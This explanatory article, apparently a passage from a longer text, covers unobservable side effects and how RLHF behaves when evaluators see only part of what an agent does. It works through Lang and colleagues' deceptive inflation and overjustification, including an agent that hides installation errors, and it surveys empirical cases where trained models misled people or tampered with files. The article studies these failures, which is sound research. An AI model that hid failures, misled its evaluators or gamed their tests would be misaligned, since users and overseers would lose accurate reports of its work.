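# Side effects that neither an AI agent nor its human evaluators can observe

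## What makes a side effect invisible, and to whom?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in order to complete a task, such as a robot that vacuums a flat or a program that installs software. Its actions usually also cause changes that the task did not require, which are called *side effects*. Some are harmless and a few are welcome, but researchers worry about the ones that do damage. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the example of a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The quickest route crosses a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. This happens without any malfunction, because the robot's model of the room contains everything it needs to move boxes quickly but no information about rugs.

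Designers cannot list every side effect in advance, so they commonly have people judge what the agent does and train the agent on those judgements. The *evaluator* is whoever supplies the judgements, either a person or a system standing in for one. The feedback does not reflect harm that the evaluator neither sees nor correctly suspects, and the agent's own sensors miss some of this harm too.

### States, observations and returns

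The terms *state* and *observation* come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns by trial and reward. The *state* is everything true of the world at a given moment, and nobody has access to all of it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and a robot who share one state but each receive their own *observations* of it. The robot gets joint angles and camera images, while the person gets light and sound.

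*Partial observability* means that different states can produce the same observation, so the observer cannot tell them apart. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same whether the plates inside are whole or chipped. The agent and its human evaluators each have their own observations, so one may notice an effect that the other misses.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores a state, and the *return* is the total reward of a whole course of events. In the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T has the return

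G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γ^T R(s_T),

where R is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance might bring. R scores states and not observations, so a ruined rug lowers the return whether or not anybody looks at it.

A *learned penalty* is a cost for side effects that the agent estimates from human feedback and subtracts from its task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues build theirs in three steps. The agent gathers feedback, for instance by asking a person to approve or reject particular actions. It fits a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has judged. Then it plans its task afresh with the predicted penalty included. In their box-pushing task each move costs one unit of time, and a push over the worst kind of surface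 carries a penalty of 10. Subtract that penalty from the task reward, and a detour of up to nine extra moves beats a single push over the rug. (Their own agent ranks the task above the penalty and has a fixed allowance of task performance that it may give up to avoid harm. Subtraction is the simpler arrangement.)

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward to human comparisons and then trains the agent to maximise it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form, working with Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

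1. The agent acted under its current policy, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusted its estimates to fit all the comparisons so far, and the agent went on training against the new estimates.

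Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

To turn choices into numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(β × (G₁ − G₂)), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two courses of events, and β, a positive number, measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better one. If the returns are equal, each option has an even chance of being picked. With β = 1, a lead of 2 gives the first option an 88% chance, and with β = 0.5 the same lead gives 73%. The formula can also be used to infer returns from choices. If β is 1 and an evaluator picks the first option 88% of the time, its return must be 2 higher. Enough comparisons therefore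 determine the return of every course of events, up to one constant added to all of them, which never changes which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Skalse and others, and stress that it requires the evaluator to see the full state.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. These random errors average out over many comparisons. But an evaluator who can never see part of the environment, such as a rug, makes the same error every time, so more comparisons don't correct it. What the agent then learns depends on what the evaluator believes about the unseen part. Lang and colleagues identify two ways this learning can go wrong, deceptive inflation and overjustification.

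Language models brought RLHF into wide use. In the standard recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Developers now also use other models as judges and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, rewards that a program can check. These add evaluators, but each still has a limited view; a software test, for example, registers only the behaviour it covers.

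### Who misses what

A side effect can be invisible to the evaluator, the agent, or both. Even if neither can observe it, the agent may be able to infer it from what it knows about how the world works.

Some side effects are invisible only to the evaluator. Suppose a kitchen robot chips a plate while emptying the dishwasher. Force sensors in its gripper register the knock, but it slides the plate into the middle of the stack, and the owner sees a tidy cupboard. Lang and colleagues model this case mathematically, with an agent that sees the full state and evaluators who do not. Their example is ChatGPT, whose users rate its answers with a thumbs up or down without opening the web pages it read. Since the agent has the missing information, evaluators might hope to get it by asking, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

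The reverse also happens, when an evaluator can observe a side effect that the agent cannot. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) cites a robot vacuum in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The owner of such a vacuum can see the mess, but the vacuum tracks only the dirt to remove and the floor to cover. Feedback can help here because the evaluator knows more than the agent, although the agent may perceive nothing of the effect except the penalty.

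Conversational systems are in a similar position with their users. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats a user's beliefs, goals and mood as part of the state, which a language model cannot observe directly because it receives only text and clicks. A curt "fine" may come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up. A reward model that receives only the current message must give both the same score, but one that tracks the history can sometimes distinguish them.

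Suppose a heating controller saves money by switching off the boiler in January while the family is away, and a pipe freezes and splits inside a wall. The wall has no sensor, and all the family sees for now is a smaller heating bill. But the controller has the weather forecast, so if its model of the world included freezing pipes, it could have foreseen the damage that neither it nor the family observed.

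Business software often produces this situation. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) set language-model agents to work in a company database where automatic rules react to each change. In one example, an agent assigns a device to an employee and gets back a success message. Unseen by the agent, a rule then lowers the employee's security clearance because they now hold more than three devices, and the lower clearance triggers another rule that takes away equipment the employee already had. The agent sees only the success message, so anyone who reads only its report will also miss these changes.

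On 50 long tasks of this sort, GPT-5.1 reached the goal 22% of the time, but only 2% of the time without breaking a constraint. When Gupta and colleagues gave it a log of every database change, those figures rose to 32% and 14%. Missing observations therefore explain part of the failure. The researchers attribute the rest to agents that plan for the next action to succeed but don't trace its consequences. Even with the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four models they tested, reached the goal without breaking a constraint in only 30% of tasks. All four models date from late 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap between working with and without the log matters more than the exact percentages.

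Some side effects can be neither observed nor inferred. Suppose a robot mops with a polish whose maker has changed the recipe without changing the label, and the new ingredient kills fish in the stream where the drain ends. Even if the robot and its owner read the label and know plenty of chemistry, they can't infer the harm because they have no evidence of the new ingredient.

An agent using the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, picks a tool by its written description and cannot inspect the code behind it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool that offers to convert a "local" PDF file but uploads the file to an external service. Across 19,200 tools, an automated checker found a mismatch between description and code in 9.93%. Undeclared side effects made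 up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about one tool in forty overall. The checker relies on a language model, but 96% of the mismatches it flagged in a sample of real tools were genuine. An agent that knew this base rate could be wary of tools in general, but it could not tell from the descriptions which tools had undeclared side effects.

Reading the code would reveal the effect. Whether an effect can be inferred depends on what the agent and its evaluators know, and this changes as they learn. The rules in the company database are as opaque as the polish to an agent that has never encountered them. An agent that has tried small changes and studied the results could predict what the rules do, and Gupta and colleagues recommend this kind of probing.

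### Perceiving an effect and having a concept of it

A side effect can go unnoticed even when sensors record it. Bobu and colleagues distinguish what a party observes from its *representation*, the smaller set of features it extracts from those observations to make decisions. An effect can be lost at either stage. A robot with no camera pointing at the floor doesn't perceive the rug. But even if a camera captures the rug in every frame, a robot whose representation records only whether it is pushing a box can't distinguish pushing the box over a rug from pushing it over bare boards.

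An agent that has the concept of an effect may still not know that the effect is bad. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may observe the scratch but have no information that people object to scratches. This is the easiest gap for feedback to close, because the agent already has a feature it can attach the penalty to.

Evaluators can also miss a side effect because their own representation of the task leaves it out. Bobu and colleagues cite a finding from cognitive psychology that people attend to what seems to matter for the task and ignore much of the rest. Someone judging whether a floor is clean may never consider a damp patch on the skirting board, even though it is in full view, so a wider camera angle would not help them.

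### A robot that cleans floors

For example, a robot might clean the floors of an upstairs flat by a fast method or a slow one. The fast method is worth 10 as cleaning, but it uses a solvent that has a 20% chance of seeping into the flat below, which would subtract 30 from that value. The slow method is worth 8 and never causes seepage. The evaluator watches a video that shows which method the robot used but not the flat below, and the robot has no sensor there.

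| Course of events | Chance, given the method | What the video shows | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cleaning, no seepage | 80% | Fast cleaning | 10 |
| Fast cleaning, seepage | 20% | Fast cleaning | −20 |
| Slow cleaning | 100% | Slow cleaning | 8 |

The video is the same in both fast rows, so the evaluator cannot tell a harmless cleaning from one that ruined the ceiling. The robot's sensors cannot distinguish them either, so the robot could infer the risk only if its model of the world covered solvents and old floorboards.

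The fast method's true expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the slow method's is 8. So the best policy is to always clean slowly, even though the fast method would have turned out better on four days out of five.

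## What does an agent learn when its evaluators see only part of what it did?

Whether RLHF teaches the floor robot to clean slowly depends on how likely its evaluator thinks fast cleaning is to cause seepage into the flat below. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance at 5%, when it is really 20%. Fast cleaning then looks worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, which is more than the slow method's 8, so the evaluator favours the fast clips and the robot learns the harmful method. If the evaluator put the chance above 1 in 15, the slow clips would look better. An evaluator who can't see the damage can therefore still teach the robot to avoid it, as long as they estimate its likelihood well enough.

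Lang and colleagues built a general theory of what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what an agent did. Their theory assumes that the agent itself sees the full state. With a moisture sensor in the flat below, the floor robot could also detect its side effect there, but it would still learn the fast method because the sensor wouldn't change the evaluator's judgements.

### How good events look

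The evaluator receives a series of observations o, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief about what happened. B(s | o) is the probability they give to the course of events s after seeing o. They then judge by the return they expect under this belief, which is the *observation return*:

G_obs(s) = the sum, over all s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Here O(s) is what the evaluator sees of s, and s′ ranges over every possible course of events. Two courses of events that look the same to the evaluator have the same observation return, however much their true returns differ. The theory applies whether the evaluator's belief comes from careful reasoning or wishful thinking.

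When the evaluator compares two courses of events, the sigmoid formula applies as before, but with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF works backwards from these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so any lead it infers is really a lead in how the events looked. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model settles on G_obs, up to a constant. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

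J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs over the courses of events that π produces,

when the designers wanted it to maximise J(π), the same average of the true return G. J measures how good a policy's results are, and J_obs measures how good they look. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how to build the evaluator's beliefs into training, also finds that standard RLHF infers the observation return.

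This result requires *deterministic* observations, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation, though different states may produce the same one. For example, a log can be deterministic even if it stays empty both when a program never ran and when it failed silently. A camera with random noise doesn't meet the requirement. The evaluator's choices then reflect an average over everything they might have seen, and working backwards from that average no longer gives exact differences in G_obs.

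### Overestimation and underestimation

An evaluator can rate a course of events too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define

- the overestimation error, E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and
- the underestimation error, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are a policy's errors averaged over the courses of events it produces. An evaluator who believes the chance of seepage is 5% always values fast cleaning at 8.5. If nothing seeps, fast cleaning is worth 10, and the evaluator underestimates it by 1.5. If the solvent seeps, it is worth −20, and the evaluator overestimates it by 28.5. The average underestimation is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the average overestimation is 0.2 × 28.5 = 5.7. Slow cleaning has neither error.

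For any course of events, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the errors is zero and the other is the whole gap. Averaging over a policy's courses of events gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

For fast cleaning, this is 4 + 5.7 − 1.2 = 8.5. An agent can therefore raise J_obs by getting better results, making the evaluator overestimate it more, or making the evaluator underestimate it less. RLHF rewards a point gained in any of these ways equally.

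Lang and colleagues name two kinds of bad behaviour that this makes possible, and define both by comparison with the best policy, the one with the highest J:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy and also a lower J.

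In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. If he sweeps the dirt under the couch, the house looks cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. If he carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, he is overjustifying. His parents get a truer idea of how much he has done, but the cleaning takes longer and he keeps interrupting them while they watch television.

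### Why at least one of them must occur

In their Theorem 4.5, Lang and colleagues assume deterministic observations and compare a best policy π* with a policy π_obs that RLHF selects. Suppose that π_obs is not truly the best, and that π* does not look the best. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes four steps:

1. RLHF selects the policy that looks best, and π* is not one of those, so J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*).
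2. π* is truly best and π_obs is not, so J(π_obs) < J(π*).
3. The gap between J_obs and J is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*. That gap equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁻(π_obs) > Ē⁺(π*) − Ē⁻(π*).
4. Rearranging gives [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0, so at least one bracket is positive. If overestimation has risen, step 1 supplies the other half of the definition of deceptive inflation. If underestimation has fallen, step 2 supplies the other half of the definition of overjustification.

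When training maximises J_obs, a worse policy can win only through the evaluator's errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. For a worse policy to look best, its gap between J_obs and J must exceed the best policy's gap by at least the true return it loses. Fast cleaning loses 8 − 4 = 4 in true return, and its gap is 4.5 larger.

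### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues apply the theorem to deliberately simple installation tasks. In Example A, an agent works in a user's terminal and the evaluator reads only the log. After installing the drivers for a graphics card, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. If it tries, it can log normally or add "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages. The log shows a successful installation either way.

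Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's reward, and installing CUDA adds 10 more. A failed attempt subtracts 5, perhaps because it breaks something else on the computer, as Emmons suggested on AXRP. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which measures how much the evaluator minds. Suppose r is 5 and the installation succeeds half the time.

If the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 5 = −9. Suppose the evaluator's *suspicion*, the probability they give to a hidden failure, is 0.3. They then expect a return of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2 from the silent log. When a failure appears in the log, they know the return is −4, so they prefer the silent log.

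| What the agent does after the drivers | True value J | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | How good it looks, J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA, logs normally | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Under normal logging, a success is worth 11 and a failure −4, for an average of 3.5. With hiding, a success is still worth 11. A failure is actually worth −9, for a true average of 1, but it looks to evaluators like −2, for an apparent average of 4.5. RLHF therefore selects hiding. This is deceptive inflation because both the overestimation and J_obs, the apparent average, are higher than under normal logging.

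Hiding looks better whenever the silent log looks better than an open failure, that is, when 1 − suspicion × (5 + r) is greater than −4. This gives the condition

suspicion < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the threshold is one half. At a suspicion of 0.6, the silent log looks worth −5 to the evaluator, and the agent learns to log its failures. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, because a success looks the same with or without the trick. A stronger dislike of hidden failures lowers the threshold (to a quarter when r = 15), but it matters only to the extent that the evaluator suspects a hidden failure, so an evaluator with no suspicion would reward hiding failures, however much they dislike it.

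When suspicion is exactly one half, the two ways of installing look equally good. RLHF might then train the agent to hide, but this would not meet the definition of deceptive inflation because J_obs is no higher. To exclude ties like this, the theorem requires that the best policy does not look best.

### Paying for proof

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that r is 1. An honest attempt is then worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so the agent should install only the drivers, for a return of 1. But that produces a silent log, which an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 values at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, lower than the honest attempt. When Lang and colleagues ran this case, the trained agent made the honest attempt, which showed the evaluator that it wasn't attempting the installation in secret. This is overjustification,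 in which the agent reduces the evaluator's average underestimation, here from 5.4 to 0, but also lowers the true return, here from 1 to −2.5.

The agent would not have learned to stop if its evaluators had been less suspicious, either. When it tries to install CUDA with errors hidden, the evaluators can see a success, but a failure leaves the same log as stopping would. So hiding errors always looks better to them than stopping.

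In this case the evaluator's caution causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Emmons gave a household example on AXRP: a robot washes the dishes in a room without a camera, then carries out a porcelain plate only to show that it is clean, and might drop it on the way.

In Example B, proving success to the evaluator carries a penalty. The agent has installed Python, a programming language, and should now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records errors but shows nothing if the installation succeeds. With the "--verbose" option, the log also records success, but in long output that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with having Python alone, installing NumPy adds 5 to the payoff, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and the long output subtracts 1. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows nothing after Python, the agent may have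 installed NumPy successfully or skipped it. What matters is the evaluator's *trust*, which is the probability they give to the successful installation.

| What the agent does after Python | True value | How good it looks at a trust of 0.1 | How good it looks at a trust of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
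| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

An evaluator whose trust is below 0.3 teaches the agent to log verbosely, which is overjustification. Above 0.3, the evaluator teaches it to skip the work and take the credit, which is deceptive inflation. Default logging is the best policy, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust, because its log is identical to the log from skipping the work when the agent succeeds and shows the failure when the agent fails.

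Skipping NumPy at a trust of 0.9 also meets the definition of overjustification. With default logging, the evaluator makes a small average underestimate of 0.25, and skipping removes it but lowers the true return by 2. Lang and colleagues mark the case as both. The term therefore isn't limited to agents that make an extra effort to prove something.

Overjustification has the appeal of giving the evaluator more accurate beliefs. Emmons told AXRP that he sees it as a trade-off between being well informed and getting the task done, rather than as a new danger, and he accepted the interviewer's suggestion that it is partly a tax on caution. It resembles what economists call costly signalling, where someone takes on a burden to demonstrate a quality that others can't observe, such as by taking a hard degree to impress employers. But in costly signalling the burden falls on the signaller, whereas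 an agent trained by RLHF collects a higher reward and the burden falls on the people it works for.

Lang and colleagues checked both examples in simulation. A program stood in for the evaluator and supplied exactly the choice probabilities the theory prescribes. They fitted a reward for each state to these choices and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They repeated this for many combinations of penalty and belief, with the installation succeeding half the time. In Example A, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold. In Example B, the agent behaved as predicted in all but four cases, where it logged verbosely although the theory predicted it would skip NumPy.

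The simulation could have failed to match the theory, because its reward model had to build each score from rewards for single states, whereas in the theory the reward model can give any score to a whole course of events. But the simulated evaluator was built to follow the theory, so the experiment tests the learning and is no evidence about how people judge.

### Deception without intention

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to what the agent wants or what it knows about its evaluator. Lang and colleagues start from a definition by Park and others, under which a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Emmons described the result on AXRP as a trial-and-error account of deception. If an agent exploring at random adds "2>/dev/null" to a command and the feedback improves, training makes the agent do it more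 often, even if it has no idea why the evaluator was pleased.

Other researchers, including Ward and colleagues in 2023, use "deception" only for systems that intend to deceive. On their definition, an agent that found the trick by accident would not be deceiving anyone. The user's computer would still be broken, and someone who searched the agent's reasoning for a deceptive plan might find nothing.

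The incentive extends to damage that the agent did not cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent sometimes gets a very bad start by chance. It could then earn extra reward by taking one step longer, but the delay would reveal the bad start to the evaluator. RLHF can select the policy that gives up the extra reward and moves on at once, because the evaluator then can't tell the bad start from a good one.

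Because the definition ignores intention, it needs another standard for how much the evaluator ought to know, and it uses the best policy as that standard. Emmons told AXRP that the group considered an agent that does nothing when it could be reading out the phone book. The evaluator would know more if the agent read, but nobody would call its silence deceptive. The definition counts only the evaluator's errors about the return, which limits it to facts that the evaluator cares about. Comparing those errors with the errors under the best policy means that the definition requires only as much accuracy as comes with doing the task well.

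This standard can be lenient, because an agent counts as honest if it leaves slightly smaller false impressions than the best policy, even when the best policy leaves large ones. It can also be harsh. If the best policy would explain everything very well as it worked, an ordinary agent that explains less may count as deceptive. The group considered letting users choose their own reference policy, but Emmons said that this changed the definition's meaning too much to be safe. The proof would allow some choice, since it works with any reference policy that is truly better than the agent's but looks worse.

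### How far the result reaches

The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which many developers now use. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts a language model directly to fit the evaluator's comparisons. In 2023 Hejna and Sadigh studied a method that includes DPO as a special case, and showed that the resulting policy maximises an implicit reward that fits the evaluator's choices as closely as possible. Lang and colleagues point out that if those choices rest on partial observations, the return implied by that reward is again G_obs, and the same two failures follow.

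Emmons suspects that the trade-off arises in any process that maximises how good people believe the results are. He and the AXRP interviewer discussed a case with no training, where people pick whichever system looks best to them. The proof supports his suspicion, because RLHF matters to it only as the process that selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

The theory assumes that evaluators' mistakes follow the sigmoid formula exactly, which makes them more consistent than real evaluators. In an AXRP interview, Emmons agreed that this assumption is generous and that the failures appear despite it. A different pattern of answers would not always help either. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no answers from the evaluator would lead the agent to choose the best action. The agent has three actions, two of which lead to outcomes that look the same. The better of these two is the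 best action overall, but it occasionally produces the third outcome, which looks different. If the evaluator's answers favour the shared appearance, the agent picks the worse of the two, which always produces it. If they favour the other appearance, the agent picks the third action.

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and how the world works, and reasons perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J. In Example A, such an evaluator would know that an agent with the hiding policy never simply stops, so they would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value hiding at 1. They could even score the policy correctly without seeing anything, by calculating its outcomes.

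Real evaluators can't do this, partly because the policy changes in response to what they believe. If the evaluator's suspicion is 0.3, the agent in Example A learns to hide its errors. Every silent log then comes from a hidden failure, so the suspicion should have been 1. If the suspicion is above one half, the agent logs its failures, and the evaluator sees no more silent logs and never finds out whether the suspicion was justified. That does no harm when installing CUDA is the right choice. But when the agent ought to stop after the drivers, the same suspicion can lead it to attempt CUDA needlessly, and the evaluator again sees no silent logs that could correct the suspicion. Emmons told AXRP that evaluators could in principle choose how suspicious to be based on what the agent will learn, but that the group had not analysed how training reaches such a balance.

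*RLHS* (2025) raises a different limitation, that the theory leaves out consequences for the user after the interaction ends. Someone may be content with an AI's advice, act on it and regret it a month later. In that case the evaluator has mispredicted the future, and a complete record of what the agent did would not have helped.

### When hiding information helps

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent should sometimes withhold information, although Example A might suggest that it never should. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. In the partially observable version, each may see things that the other doesn't. The assistant gains nothing by looking good, so if it hides something, it does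 so for the person's benefit.

An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person more information. A shortened log gives less information than the full one because anyone could produce the short log from the full log, but couldn't recover the full log from the short one.

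In one example, the assistant again installs CUDA with an even chance of success, this time on a machine with logging switched off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant first switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation succeeds and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the agent in Example A, which hid them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

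This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the software, and it can't tell the person. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal by itself destroys information, but a person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, the best joint solution may require individual actions that interfere with what the person observes, but never a policy that leaves the person less informed overall. If the assistant can explain itself freely, it doesn't need interfering actions either. They add that in practice explanations take time and people may misunderstand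 them.

These results assume that the person responds to the assistant in the best possible way. The assistant has further reasons to interfere if the person sometimes chooses badly, as people do, especially when the options are close in value. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal chances. A long manual page gives the exact difference, while a short summary only tells the person which setting is better, leaving an expected difference of 4. If the person chooses by the sigmoid formula with β = 1, they gain 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual leads to a worse result because a person who learns that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27% of the time.

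In a less comfortable example, an assistant wants to know whether a person prefers computers built around graphics processors or ordinary ones. Only ordinary ones are available, so it makes one of them look like the other kind and watches which one the person picks. This misleads the person, but the assistant uses what it learns to make better choices for them later. It wouldn't need to mislead them if the two could tell each other what they know.

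Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random qualities. The person could see one quality of every product, and the assistant could see the other quality of some products. The assistant could hide products from the person. When it had no private information, every product it hid made the outcome worse. The more it knew, the more it helped to hide some products, but hiding too many left the person's own information unused. When the person chose almost at random, however, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself.

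A blanket penalty for hiding information would therefore discourage some useful behaviour. Lang and colleagues' definitions avoid this by comparing an agent with the best policy and counting only the hiding that goes beyond what the best policy does. But that comparison requires knowing the true return. An evaluator who sees only a filtered list can't tell whether the assistant removed the versions that wouldn't work or the evidence of its own mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they filter what people see and let people switch the filter off.

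## Do trained systems exploit what their evaluators cannot see?

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated evaluator that made exactly the mistakes the theory assumes. Human and language-model evaluators make other mistakes, and training may never find the behaviour that exploits them. To find out whether it does, an experiment has to measure separately how good the agent's results looked to the evaluator and how good they were.

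The two measurements help distinguish deceptive inflation and overjustification from plain error, where the evaluator misjudges some results but the agent doesn't drift towards the ones the evaluator overrates. Outside toy problems, nobody knows the best policy, so experimenters usually compare the trained agent with the same agent before training, or with one trained on the true score.

### Early cases

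The best-known case is an anecdote from OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, about work by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the single viewpoint in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes. The original researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

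This is inflation, though the post gives no success rates. Simulators usually give a robot's policy the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, so the policy probably had the depth information that the human evaluators lacked.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model altered a file without the knowledge of a simulated evaluator, which then believed that the model had completed a checklist. This is also inflation, and the model had the information the evaluator lacked because it made the change itself. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that Denison and colleagues had trained the model on deliberately flawed rewards that steered it towards known kinds of misleading behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little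 evidence about how often ordinary training would have the same result.

Wen and colleagues tested whether standard RLHF misleads people without any such steering. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgements of this task, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest of the available tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

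People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
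| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Lack of effort doesn't explain the rise in evaluators' errors, because the people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and passed every test that the evaluators thought of. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

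Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the task, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This control is the study's closest approximation to the best policy, and it supports calling the main result inflation.

It is less clear that the models had any information the evaluators lacked. The evaluators had the whole passage or program but not enough time to check it. The models did not have the right answers, so a small model may often have been wrong without representing the mistake internally. The programming reward fits the theory more closely, because the automatic evaluator used in training ran two tests and had no information about how the program behaved on the others.

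In a small experiment in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), an agent moves around a five-by-five grid until it reaches either a diamond, which is good, or a ghost, which is bad. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares is randomly placed under oversight or left without it. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the evaluator, a simple program, can't tell a diamond from a ghost. The agent sees the whole grid, including which squares are under oversight.

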